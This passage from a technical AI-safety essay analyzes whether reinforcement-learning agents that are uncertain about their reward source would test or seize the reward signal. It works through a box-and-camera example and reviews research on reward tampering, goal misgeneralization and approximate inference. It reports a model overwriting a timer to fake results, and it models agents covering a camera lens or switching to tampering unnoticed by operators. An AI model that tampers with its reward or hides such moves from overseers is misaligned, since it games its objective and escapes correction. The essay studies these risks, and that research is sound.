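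Slides by de Font Reaulx (2026) formalize the idea that an agent can learn from reward without pursuing it. In a standard Markov decision process, the agent both learns from reward and maximizes it. In the alternative, a hidden parameter θ determines what is valuable, and the agent maximizes that value and treats rewards only as observations. This doesn't settle the question about tampering, which now depends on which values of θ the agent's model allows. If some possible value makes the reward signal itself valuable, the model still contains the signal hypothesis, and the agent has the same reason to test it. If no possible value does, the designer has excluded that hypothesis from the model.

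The hosts also asked Cohen about evolution, which selected people for reproductive success even though most people don't pursue it as such. He answered that evolution is slow and acts only on lives that people actually live, so it has had no time to adapt anyone to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a world model can simulate situations in which a proxy and the real objective diverge, and correct the agent's policy for them in advance.

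That answer assumes the world model represents the box and the camera reading separately. If it has one variable for both, reward follows the box in every imagined future, including those with paper over the lens. Training on imagined data would then make the agent favor the world-state hypothesis more strongly than before.

The argument from unfamiliar games leaves a similar gap. It shows that a capable agent must learn what to aim for from what it observes, which I find hard to dispute, but not that the agent distinguishes the observation from the event observed. An agent could play a new game very well while treating the displayed score and the events behind it as the same thing, so long as nothing in its experience separated them. The argument also applies only to agents that keep learning from reward. If developers freeze the network before using it, nothing that happens afterwards can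 change its model of where reward comes from. Cohen expects frozen agents to be of limited use in some contexts, which is a forecast about what developers will want.

Turner has since given up his argument that a network learns about reward too late in training for reward-seeking to become its main goal. He now accepts that this argument fails for language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. He and Cohen now seem close to agreement on whether the signal hypothesis is available to such a model, but they still disagree about whether training gives that hypothesis any influence over what the model does.

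The available evidence doesn't settle whether the agent's model contains both hypotheses. Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an Anthropic study that tried to lead a Claude model gradually into modifying its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. He reads this as support for his prediction, and it does count against a strong drive to tamper. But the model may have seldom considered tampering, or considered it and decided against it, and Turner points out that different motivations can produce identical behaviour.

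Commenters on his post raised a less clear-cut case, in which a model told to minimize a function's running time overwrote the timer to return zero. One suggested that this looked like real interference with reward. Another counted the timer as an input to the reward function, "akin to a camera". On the second reading, the model did roughly what the agent with the slip of paper does, though a single anecdote is little evidence of why it did so.

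### Plans that aim at learned values

Turner's argument is mainly about networks that act without an explicit planner. Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, reaches a related conclusion about agents that have one. His agent learns a model of the world, a model of its immediate rewards and a value function, which estimates longer-term rewards. It then picks the plan that scores highest under these models. It cannot evaluate an imagined plan with the real reward function, so it plans for whatever its learned values favour.

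Byrnes compares the process that updates those values to a simple-minded demon with access to an agent's desires. If the agent had rated an event at 10 and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the rating of whatever the agent had in mind at the time, without understanding what caused the reward. The concept of the reward signal might get some of the credit, but so will food, friendship and everything else that regularly precedes reward. Byrnes therefore thinks a weak drive towards the signal, which competes with other desires, is more likely than a drive that overrides them all.

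The signal might get no credit. If credit goes mainly to things that happen slightly before an unexpected reward, the signal arrives too late to get much of it. Byrnes also describes an effect called "finders keepers". Once the agent can predict a reward from one concept, it makes no more errors about that reward, which leaves nothing to correct. A child who has learned that candy is rewarding may later learn about the neural signals that candy sets off, without coming to desire the signals. However, the learning process may favour simple functions of sensory input over abstract concepts, and a camera reading is closer to sensory input than the state of the world is.

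A small calculation shows how "finders keepers" would work with the box and the camera. Let the agent predict

reward = u × (number on the box) + v × (number the camera reads)

and let it correct u and v after each error, in proportion to the number that each one multiplies. Suppose it learns about the box first, so that u reaches 1 while v is 0. When it later discovers the camera, its predictions are already perfect and v stays at 0. It also expects to gain nothing by covering the lens, because changing what the camera reads makes no difference to its prediction.

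Now a paper marked 1 falls across the lens while the box shows 0.4. The agent predicts 0.4 and receives 1. The correction raises both coefficients, but it raises v more than u. If covered and uncovered steps keep alternating, only u = 0 and v = 1 fit every step, and the agent gradually approaches those values if the corrections are small enough. A concept whose coefficient is zero can therefore gain weight later, as long as the model contains it, but an agent whose model has no variable for the camera reading has no v to correct.

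Byrnes's account explains how an agent could know all about its reward channel and still not plan around it. How far the account applies depends on the agent's design. A planner that models both hypotheses about future reward and weighs them as the Bayes-optimal agent does would act on the signal hypothesis before any credit had accumulated. Byrnes draws heavily on the human brain, and he leaves open whether a robot would try to take a remote-control reward button from its operators. He also suggests that designers with good enough tools might find the concept of the reward signal in the world model and fix its desirability at neutral.

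### The coin that an agent overlooked

Experiments on game-playing networks give some idea of how easily training can drop the distinction between two goals. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a computer-generated level to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and every other outcome gives 0. The coin is always at the far right in the training levels but can be anywhere in the test levels. In the test levels, the trained agents tend to jump over the coin and carry on to the right-hand wall. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, since two goals fitted the training data and the agent learned the unintended one.

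Trinh and colleagues trained such an agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm whose name is unrelated to μ-prox. They also trained an expert agent on the test levels. The first agent then played those levels and could ask for help at any step. When it did, the expert chose the action for that step. Each experiment covered 1,000 generated levels.

At first, the agent asked for help whenever its action probabilities showed enough uncertainty, which was measured in five ways. All five did better than no help, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. It rarely asked when it encountered the coin in the middle of a level, which was the situation that differed from training.

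Trinh and colleagues next tried an anomaly detector, a separate network that learns what the training data look like and flags anything far from them. It barely improved on the first methods when it worked from the raw image, but did better when it worked from the agent's own features. An agent that asked for help at random moments clearly beat the uncertainty measures and roughly matched the anomaly detectors. The researchers suspect that random requests did well because many came early in the level, before the agent had made its mistake.

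Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers on the test levels to find out how much better a method could be. At each step, a helper chose between the agent's action and the expert's. The helper given the raw image called on the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper given only the agent's features called on the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and tended to do so near ledges. They infer that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all.

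The inference is plausible but indirect. Many of the coins in the helpers' training levels were on ledges, so asking for help near ledges already worked very well. A helper that had learned to do this would gain little by also extracting weak information about the coin from the features. Training a classifier to predict the coin's position from those features would have tested the inference more directly.

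*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison by the same four researchers, tested 23 methods of deciding when to ask for help across 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. Asking at random again did surprisingly well, and no method came first in more than three environments. In 15 of the 19, helpers trained on the test conditions did better with raw observations than with only the agent's features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues take this to suggest that an agent trained only to do its task does not acquire useful, "easily extractable" information about its own uncertainty. This conclusion is more careful than their earlier one because the information may still be present but hard to extract.

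*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined another network that had much the same fault but had kept the relevant information. The agent was trained to find cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent went to the empty corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. They found several channels in the network that tracked the cheese's location. An agent that ignores an object may therefore still represent it, so its behavior alone doesn't show whether the object is missing from its model or outweighed.

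None of these experiments tests the signal hypothesis. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand wall are both goals within the game, and neither concerns the channel that delivers reward. The PPO agent also keeps no explicit probabilities over explanations of its reward, and it was not trained on the test levels, so it could not learn from missing the coin. In the interview, Cohen describes goal misgeneralization as a failure of open-mindedness. He says a rational agent would try whichever goal seemed more plausible and change its behaviour at once if no reward came. He expects agents that cannot do this to be less capable, so if he is right, agents should accidentally exclude hypotheses in this way less often as they improve.

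The condition under which the coin apparently dropped out does carry over. During training, the agent could learn nothing from the coin's position that it could not learn from the right-hand wall. Likewise, if a camera has never malfunctioned, an agent can learn nothing from it beyond what the box shows, and a network trained only on reward could lose the distinction in the same way. The comparison is weaker for an agent built on a pretrained world model, because that model has learned about cameras from data unrelated to the agent's reward. Designers also cannot count on such an accident to remove the hypothesis they fear, because in CoinRun the goal that apparently went missing was the one the designers intended.

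## Point estimates of the world model

An agent whose model class contains both hypotheses may still plan with a single model. Fitting one model takes less computation than any other substitute for a posterior. The agent can either keep only the most probable hypothesis or merge the hypotheses into a blended predictor, which outputs the average of the rewards they predict for each action.

### Two agents with one model each

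Keeping only the best model makes predictions overconfident, as Self and Cheeseman showed in *Bayesian Prediction for Artificial Intelligence* (1987). In one of their examples, a manufacturer estimates that 6% of its pins are defective and guarantees at most 10 defective pins in a box of 100. If the true rate is exactly 6%, 3.8% of boxes will break the guarantee. But if the estimate came from a sample of only 100 pins, the true rate could easily be higher, and averaging over all the possible rates gives a 9.9% chance that a box breaks the guarantee. Using only the 6% estimate gives the right average number of defects but less than half the correct risk of breaking the guarantee.

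In the 100-step example, an agent that keeps only the most probable hypothesis drops the signal hypothesis when p = 0.1. It then expects 80 from working, 79.7 from testing first, 70 from splitting and 20 from seizing, so it works for all 100 steps, whereas the exact agent would test first.

At p = 0.6 the same procedure drops the world-state hypothesis. The agent expects 100 from seizing, 95 from splitting and 80 from working. Testing first also comes to 100, because the slip of paper gives a reward of 1 while it is up. But the agent is already certain of the test's result, so with even a slight penalty for using the paper, it seizes the signal at once. Under exact beliefs, seizing is the worst of the four plans, worth 68 compared with 80 for working, 85 for splitting and 91.9 for testing first. Collapsing the posterior to one hypothesis therefore suppresses tampering at p = 0.1 but causes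 it, without a test, at p = 0.6.

The blended predictor assigns a reward of 0.8 per step to working, 0.7 + 0.25p to splitting, 0.2 + 0.8p to seizing and 0.5 + 0.5p to the slip of paper. It leads to the same choices among the three lasting plans (working, splitting and seizing) as the planner that averages over both hypotheses without expecting to learn. That planner stores p, which an engineer could read, whereas the blended predictor stores only the averages. An output of 0.28 for seizing could come from p = 0.1, or from a single hypothesis on which seizing always gives a reward of 0.28.

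| Belief p in the signal hypothesis | Exact agent | Most-probable-model agent | Blended-predictor agent (lasting plans only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5% | Works | Works | Works |
| 1.5% to 40% | Tests | Works | Works |
| 40% to 50% | Tests | Works | Splits |
| 50% to 91% | Tests | Seizes | Splits |
| Above 91% | Tests | Seizes | Seizes |

The last column leaves out the slip of paper, which the blended-predictor agent would never use to learn. Above p = 0.8, though, the agent expects more reward from a step with the paper up than from a step of any lasting plan. At p = 0.85, for example, it expects 0.925 from holding up the paper, 0.9125 from splitting and 0.88 from seizing. An agent free to use the paper for a single step would hold it up for that reward alone, and would therefore run the test without intending to learn from it.

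Which model is most probable also depends on how finely the agent divides its hypotheses. Suppose p is 0.6, but the agent splits the signal hypothesis into three versions (the camera reading, the number on the wire and the value in memory) and gives each a probability of 0.2. The world-state hypothesis, at 0.4, is now the most probable single model, so the agent works instead of seizing. An exact agent or a blended predictor would add the three probabilities together and behave as before.

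### Why one model leaves nothing to learn

A test has value because its result might change the agent's plan. If the agent imagines every future with the same model, the plan that looks best before the test still looks best afterwards, whatever the result.

At p = 0.1, the blended predictor gives testing first a value of 79.75, slightly less than working throughout. The exact value is 81.73, which is 1.98 higher because it includes the 10% chance of switching to seizing and gaining 0.2 on each of 99 steps. An agent with one model therefore does not satisfy Cohen and colleagues' second assumption, that the agent weighs what it gives up to learn something against what it would gain from the knowledge.

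Randomness in the predictor doesn't restore this value by itself. The blended predictor could output a 10% chance that seizing gives a reward of 1 and a 90% chance that it gives 0.2. If the planner samples independently from those probabilities at every step, it treats uncertainty about the reward as randomness in the environment. After an imagined reward of 1, its expected reward for seizing again is still 0.28.

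A predictor that takes the whole history as its input can avoid the problem. After an imagined reward of 1, it can predict 1 for every later step of seizing. The exact Bayesian mixture works this way, and planning with it is Bayes-optimal even though it is formally one predictor. A single network could therefore represent several hypotheses. But it would have to learn from its training data that an early result like this predicts later ones, and a record of normal operation contains no examples involving the slip of paper.

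### Refitting the model

After their first estimate, most agents collect more data, refit the model and revise the plan. How much this helps depends on what the current plan lets them observe.

The agent that works at p = 0.1 sees only rewards that both hypotheses predict, so refitting always returns the same model. If the signal hypothesis is true, the agent never discovers that it could earn 1 per step.

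The agent that seizes at p = 0.6 immediately learns which hypothesis is true. If it is the world-state hypothesis, the agent receives 0.2 instead of the 1 it predicted, and refitting switches it to the correct model. If it can then take the card away from the camera, it works for the other 99 steps and collects 79.4 in total, only 0.6 less than if it had worked from the start. If it can't, perhaps because it has dismantled the equipment it needs for the task, it collects only 20 in total, even though its model is now correct.

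When the agent can undo a seizure and refits after every step, its expected total at p = 0.6 is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 79.4, or about 91.8, compared with 91.9 if it tests first. Refitting therefore recovers nearly all of the reward that acting without testing seemed to put at risk. At p = 0.1, the agent loses 1.7 points by never testing, and refitting recovers none of them.

The correction does little to help the designers in the box-and-camera case, where the signal hypothesis is true. Seizing yields a reward of 1, and refitting then confirms the model that led the agent to seize. The outcome can correct the model only if covering the lens fails to raise the reward, for instance because a second sensor overrides the camera.

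The designers benefit from the opposite mistake, in which the agent wrongly keeps working, but an accident can end it. For example, the camera glitches are nine times as probable under the signal hypothesis. Starting from p = 0.1, one glitch brings the odds to even and a second brings them to 9 to 1 in its favor. The agent then goes straight from full-time work to seizing, without running any suspicious experiments that watching operators could have noticed.

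Deliberate randomness has a similar effect. Developers often have an agent choose a random action on a small share of steps so that it keeps exploring. If that share is 1%, and holding up the paper is one of 1,000 equally likely actions, the agent tests the hypotheses about once every 100,000 steps without planning to.

### Certainty equivalence and incomplete learning

In this procedure, which control theorists call certainty equivalence, the agent estimates the unknown quantities and then acts as though the estimates were exact. It performs well in some standard problems, such as steering a linear system with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, trace the question of whether the estimates reach the true values to Mandl's 1974 work. He proved that they do if any two candidate models make different predictions for every action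 in every state. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that this condition fails even for two slot machines with unknown payouts, because playing one reveals nothing about the other. It also fails for the box and the camera, since both hypotheses predict the same reward for working.

Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, analyzed the case without Mandl's condition. Their agent has a finite list of models. At each step it picks the model that makes its data most probable and takes the action prescribed for that model. They showed that the estimate converges to a model that is correct about everything that happens under the policy the agent ends up following, but may be wrong about every other policy.

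If the signal hypothesis is true, an agent can still settle on the world-state hypothesis and work, because both hypotheses predict the same reward for working. If the world-state hypothesis is true, the agent can't settle on the signal hypothesis and seize, because the signal hypothesis would mispredict the reward at every step. Mete and colleagues note that the final model correctly predicts the reward from the agent's own policy, so the reward it predicts can be lower than the best the agent could actually get, but not higher. In this setting, an agent that is too optimistic about a plan corrects the error by trying it, but an agent that is too pessimistic about an untried plan may never try it and so never find out.

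The theorem doesn't show how often an agent ends up with the wrong model. In a simple setting, Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, prove that it happens with positive probability. At each step a decision maker chooses a number x and observes

y = θx + noise

where θ is an unknown constant and the noise follows a normal distribution centred on zero. The least-squares estimate of θ is the sum of all the products xy so far, divided by the sum of all the x². A fixed rule then turns the estimate into the next choice of x. In their first example, the rule is x = estimate − 1.

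If the estimate is exactly 1, the decision maker chooses x = 0 and observes only noise, so the estimate never moves again. An exact hit is unlikely, but the estimates can close in on 1 all the same. Substituting the equation for y into the estimate gives

estimate = θ + (sum of x × noise) ÷ (sum of x²)

If the sum of x² grows without limit, the error shrinks to zero and the estimate converges to θ. If the sum stays finite, x shrinks to zero, so the estimate converges to 1. Keskin and Zeevi prove that these are the only possible outcomes, and that convergence to 1 has positive probability for every true θ other than 1. They call this incomplete learning. The theorem covers every smooth rule that always rises or always falls with the estimate, as long as its steepness stays between two positive bounds.

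A low estimate can get stuck because it leads to a weak experiment, which does little to correct it. Suppose θ is 2.5, the first x is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. If the first observation is 1.1, the estimate is 1.1 and the next x is 0.1. θ then contributes only 0.25 to the next observation, while noise typically shifts it by about 3. Even with zero noise, the estimate would rise only to about 1.11. In 2,000 simulated runs with these settings, Keskin and Zeevi found that 20% converged to 1 instead of 2.5. The gap was clear after 10,000 steps, and the same runs were still near 1 after 30,000.

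They also prove that the estimate always reaches the truth if the permitted values of θ exclude the one that leads to the uninformative choice. In the box-and-camera example, the world-state hypothesis corresponds to that value, because an agent that believes this hypothesis does its work and learns nothing. Excluding it would mean deleting the hypothesis the designers want the agent to hold. Another of their remedies, limiting how much past data the estimate uses, wouldn't help here because both hypotheses fit any stretch of normal operation equally well.

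An agent that uses a blended predictor can also stop learning, even when it updates its probabilities exactly. In *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) study a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct. The chance of a sale at price x is 1.4 − 0.9x on curve A and 0.8 − 0.3x on curve B. For each customer, the seller charges the price with the highest average revenue over the two curves, then uses Bayes' rule to update on whether the customer bought.

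At a price of 1, both curves predict a sale half the time, so the seller learns nothing. The seller charges this price when the probability of curve B is two thirds. Harrison and colleagues prove that the belief can approach two thirds from either side but never cross it. By their formula, a seller who starts at even odds always ends up at two thirds if curve B is correct, and does so half the time if curve A is correct. In those cases, the lost revenue grows in proportion to the number of customers. Small experiments nearly eliminate this loss. In simulations with 2,000 customers, a seller who tried a price of 0.5 whenever the belief came near two thirds lost about as much revenue as four customers would have brought in. A seller who charged 1 instead lost the equivalent of 144 customers.

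The seller drifts towards a single belief at which learning stops. The blended-predictor agent with the camera may start at a belief where it learns nothing, because it works whenever p is below 0.4, and working is uninformative at all those values.

Exact planning doesn't guarantee complete learning either. For example, the exact agent never tests at p = 0.01. McLennan and a co-author show that an optimal planner that discounts the future heavily enough can fall into a learning trap wherever a short-sighted agent can. A longer horizon would lead the exact agent to test, but not an agent that has kept only the world-state hypothesis.

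One cure for incomplete learning makes tampering more likely. Kumar and Becker proposed in 1982 that the agent should favour models that promise more reward. In the form that Mete and colleagues give, the agent chooses the model with the highest value of

α(t) × best reward under the model + average log-probability of the data

where α(t) shrinks to zero as the number of steps t grows, but slowly enough that t × α(t) grows without limit. In the box-and-camera example, the best average reward per step is 1 on the signal hypothesis and 0.8 on the world-state hypothesis. Since the data favour neither, the bonus decides the matter and the agent seizes. Adding prior odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the world-state hypothesis only delays this. If α(t) is 1 ÷ √t, the agent switches to the signal hypothesis at step 121.

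Developers have good reason to want such optimism. Mete and colleagues added a version of it to DreamerV3, an agent that learns from imagined experience, and raised its mean score on a standard set of Atari games from 97% to 153% of the human benchmark. Their version biases the predicted transitions between states, whereas the two hypotheses differ in their rewards, so the calculation fits the 1982 method better than their agent.

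### Uncertainty in current world-model agents

Many of the leading agents that learn a world model fit just one. Dreamer 4, described in Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft entirely from recorded play. The researchers first train a transformer neural network to predict how the game will look after each action. They then train it to predict rewards by maximizing the probability it assigns to the recorded rewards. Finally, they improve the policy by training it on futures that the network generates. Dreamer and several other agents learn the model separately from the policy, which Mete and colleagues compare to certainty equivalence.

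Dreamer 4's reward predictor outputs a probability distribution. Where similar situations in the recordings led to different rewards, the distribution blends them. For something the recordings would not contain, such as the slip of paper, the output depends on which function training happened to reach, out of the many that fit the data. In this respect Dreamer 4 more closely resembles the most-probable-model agent, with the biases of its training method in place of an explicit prior. Its network takes earlier frames into account, so it could in principle adapt to what it observes, but only in ways it learned from its training data.

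DreamerV3 also samples part of its predicted state. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this kind of randomness as representing chance in the environment, and treats uncertainty about the model itself as a separate, harder problem. It reports that a single network tends to be overconfident about inputs unlike its training data.

World models for language agents often predict a single next state. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines such a model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a description of the next state. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train an agent in a text-based household game. The language model that serves as the policy proposes several actions, and the world model gives only its top prediction of what the agent would observe after each.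 A separate critic network then estimates the chance of success from each predicted observation. The method raised the agent's success rate from 63.5% to 87.5%.

The world model's predictions were exactly right for 99.7% of the observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects. Because it uses only the single preferred prediction, this system also closely resembles the most-probable-model agent, and its predictions are least accurate for actions meant to gather information. The critic may partly make up for this. If episodes in which the agent opened cabinets tended to end well, the critic can learn to rate an open cabinet highly without calculating what the agent might discover. The critic would need similar experience with the slip of paper before it could favour the test.

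One reason to fit a single world model is that training several takes more compute. To get several versions of a published world model that came with only one predictor, *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) trained three more predictors. Each new predictor was trained with about 5% of the original's training steps and 21% of its episodes, and had more than twice the original's error on held-out data.

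Some recent systems represent uncertainty about their models. *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (2026) treats a set of separately initialized world models as an approximate posterior. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares five predictions of a simulated robot's next state and cuts an imagined future short when the predictions differ too much. Such an agent might recognize that it doesn't know what follows the slip of paper, and so stop imagining before it reached the later steps that make the test worthwhile.

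## Variational approximations and other distorted posteriors

A point estimate keeps one model and discards the rest of the posterior. A variational approximation replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, fitted to match it as closely as possible. The result depends on how the mismatch is measured, and the usual measure penalizes the approximation very little for dropping an improbable hypothesis.

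### Two directions of error

That measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an exact posterior P and an approximation Q over a list of hypotheses, it comes in two directions:

reverse KL = sum of Q × ln(Q ÷ P)

forward KL = sum of P × ln(P ÷ Q)

Each sum runs over the hypotheses, and a term whose leading weight is zero counts as zero. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

If the exact posterior gives the world-state hypothesis probability 0.9 and the signal hypothesis 0.1, an approximation that assigns the signal hypothesis zero probability has a reverse KL of 1 × ln(1 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.105 nats. Its forward KL is infinite because it contains the term 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0).

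| Weights in the approximation (world-state, signal) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.105 | Infinite |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.144 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 0 and 1 | 2.303 | Infinite |

Under the reverse measure, dropping the signal hypothesis is a much smaller error than giving the two hypotheses equal weight, while the forward measure ranks these errors in the opposite order.

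Variational inference normally minimizes the reverse KL because this divergence is an average over Q, which the designers choose to be easy to sample, and because the program can minimize it without computing the constant that makes the posterior sum to 1.

The program may keep a hypothesis even when dropping it would add little error. If it could choose any weights, it would return 0.9 and 0.1, with no error in either direction. Errors arise when the permitted distributions are too simple to represent both hypotheses.

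### Approximations that have to choose

The most common simplification, the mean-field or factorized approximation, treats every parameter of the model as independent of the others. In the earlier predictor, reward is u times the number on the box plus v times the number the camera reads. The world-state hypothesis sets u to 1 and v to 0, and the signal hypothesis does the reverse. A factorized approximation might give u = 1 a probability of 0.9 and, independently, v = 1 a probability of 0.1. It would then give a probability of 9% to both being 1 and another 9% to both being 0. The first combination predicts double the observed reward and the second predicts none, so the exact posterior gives both zero probability, and the reverse KL is infinite. The only factorized distributions with a finite reverse KL put all their weight on a single hypothesis.

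*Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz, 2025) proves that mode collapse, where the approximation covers only some of the posterior's separate peaks, occurs for any two explanations that occupy opposite corners in at least two parameters. The paper also proves a version for peaks that overlap slightly, where the approximation's weight on one side shrinks towards zero as the overlap does. Both results apply to any algorithm that finds the best factorized fit, so better optimization won't prevent the collapse.

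The approximation can keep the less probable hypothesis. In their analysis, the penalty for keeping a hypothesis of weight w is ln(1 ÷ w) plus the error of fitting a factorized distribution to that hypothesis's peak. In the example, the first term is 0.105 nats for the world-state hypothesis and 2.303 for the signal hypothesis, so the signal hypothesis is kept if its fitting error is lower by more than 2.2 nats. Moderate correlations can produce that difference. A pair of normally distributed parameters with a correlation of 0.6 adds about 0.22 nats to the fitting error, so ten such pairs in the world-state hypothesis and none in its rival would be enough. An agent whose exact posterior gave the signal hypothesis 10% would then be certain of it, and would seize control of the signal without first testing which hypothesis was true.

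Sheng and colleagues propose letting the program rotate the coordinates before it factorizes. In the box and camera example, u + v equals 1 under either hypothesis, while u − v is 1 under the world-state hypothesis and −1 under the signal hypothesis. Only the difference is uncertain, taking its two values with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so a factorized distribution over the sum and difference represents the posterior exactly. Sheng and colleagues leave a general remedy for three or more peaks to future work.

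More flexible families of distributions don't generally solve the problem by themselves. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) reports that training on the reverse KL often covers only a handful of peaks, even when the approximation could represent more. In *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse*, Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié (2026) studied a target in 512 dimensions with two peaks, of weights 0.8 and 0.2. Their approximation also had two peaks, but ordinary training moved both onto the same peak of the target. Starting from a very wide distribution made no difference. Training succeeded when it began on a flattened version of the target and gradually restored the true shape. The initial flattening had to be strong enough and the schedule long enough, and stronger flattening needed a longer schedule.

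An engineer could use this remedy to keep the signal hypothesis in an agent's beliefs. The standard method might drop that hypothesis or its rival without any sign of failure in the agent's predictions about normal operation.

### Thompson sampling with a small error

*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) analyzes how such errors affect an agent's choices in bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, with unknown average rewards. The agent uses Thompson sampling but draws from an approximate posterior. The paper measures performance by regret, the reward the agent loses compared with always picking the best arm. Linear regret, which grows in proportion to the number of steps, means that the agent never stops choosing arms that lose it reward.

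Their opening example has two arms whose rewards average 0.6 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The agent starts out expecting 0.1 from the better arm and 0.9 from the worse. They ran 1,000 simulations of 100 steps with the exact posterior, with one 4.5 times as wide, and with one 0.3 times as wide. Both distortions increased regret. The agent with the wider posterior collected enough data to identify the better arm but kept trying the other. The agent with the narrower posterior mostly chose the worse arm, so it gathered too little evidence to correct its initial expectations.

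Phan and colleagues then prove a theorem about each kind of failure. They use the α-divergences, a family of measures that includes the reverse KL at α = 0 and the forward KL at α = 1.

Their first theorem covers every α above 0. For any error limit, however small, there is an approximation that stays within the limit at every step and still picks the worse arm with a constant probability. They build it by dividing the posterior weight on "arm 1 is better" by a number slightly above 1 and moving the remainder to "arm 2 is better". With a forward KL of 0.1 nats, the approximation can choose the worse arm on about 9.5% of steps. Even if the agent in the 100-step example had tested the world-state hypothesis and found it true, an error of that size could make it draw the signal hypothesis on almost one step in ten and lose 0.6 points each time it reached for the camera.

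The second theorem covers every α below 1, including the reverse KL, and requires that arm 2's rewards carry no information about how much better or worse arm 1 is. The approximation in the proof deletes the possibility that arm 1 is better and rescales the rest. If that possibility has a posterior probability of 10%, the reverse KL is again ln(1 ÷ 0.9), or 0.105 nats. The agent then always picks arm 2. Since those rewards carry no information about the ranking, the exact posterior probability of the deleted possibility stays at 10%, and the error stays at 0.105 nats for as long as the agent runs. If arm 1 is better, regret grows linearly.

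In the box-and-camera example, working is an arm of this kind. It yields 0.8 under both hypotheses, so it gives no evidence about whether seizing would yield 1 or 0.2. If an approximation deletes the signal hypothesis, the agent keeps working and never gets evidence that would increase the penalty for the deletion.

In other respects the comparison is only an analogy. Under the theorem, an approximation within the error limit can behave like this, but a particular program may not. Pulling an arm in a bandit problem has no lasting effects, whereas an agent that has dismantled its equipment can't go back to work. Phan and colleagues also study agents that choose one action at a time, but a planner that looks ahead could value the slip of paper as a step towards something else. If the planner received the approximation with the signal hypothesis deleted, though, it would see nothing to gain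 from the paper. Regret also measures the agent's loss, but when the signal hypothesis is true, the designers would want the agent to fail to learn.

Guarantees for Thompson sampling often exclude this situation by assumption. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026) discusses a construction in which an inferior action has the same rewards under every candidate model, so an agent can repeat it forever without changing its posterior. The paper's own conditions rule out such cases.

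### Forced exploration and its limits

When α is 0 or below, Phan and colleagues address the problem by having the agent, with a small probability at each step, pick an arm uniformly at random instead of sampling from its approximation. This probability must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite. Their third theorem shows that regret then grows more slowly than the number of steps, for any number of arms and any fixed error limit, under standard assumptions about the rewards and the prior.

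The random choices ensure that the agent tries every arm infinitely often, so the exact posterior converges on the best one. As the exact posterior's weight on a wrong answer falls towards zero, the reverse KL divergence grows for any approximation that still favours that answer. The divergence eventually exceeds even a large limit, so an approximation that stays within the limit has to follow the exact posterior.

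Phan and colleagues tested this in simulation on the two-armed example and on a problem with 50 arms, 3,000 steps and correlated beliefs about the arms. Forced exploration reduced the regret of the squeezed posterior and of mean-field variational inference, but not that of the stretched posterior. They also had exact Thompson sampling choose the actions, and measured the regret of the actions the approximation would have chosen given the same data. This regret was substantially lower than when the approximation chose the actions itself. When they swapped the roles, an exact sampler that learned from the approximate agent's data did about as badly as the approximate agent in the 50-armed problem. Most of the damage came from the data the agent failed to collect, and exact inference couldn't repair it later.

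The theorem describes long-run behavior, which can take a very long time to appear. In their two-armed simulation, Phan and colleagues had the agent choose at random with probability 1/t at step t. On the same schedule, an agent with 1,000 possible actions, one of which is holding up the slip of paper, would need roughly e^1000 steps, a number with 435 digits, before the expected number of times it had held up the slip reached 1. With a constant rate of 1%, this takes about 100,000 steps, as in the earlier calculation, but the agent keeps losing reward to random actions indefinitely.

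Random exploration can restore a test that takes one action, such as nudging a paper that already lies beside the lens, but it hardly ever restores a test that needs preparation. Suppose the agent must fetch paper, pick up a pen, write a 1, carry the paper to the camera and hold it in front of the lens, and that it takes each action with probability 0.01 when that action is next. The chance of all five in order is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. At one attempt a second, the agent would wait 317 years on average. An exact Thompson sampler with p = 0.1 can plan and carry out the whole sequence when it draws the signal hypothesis, if it keeps that draw for long enough.

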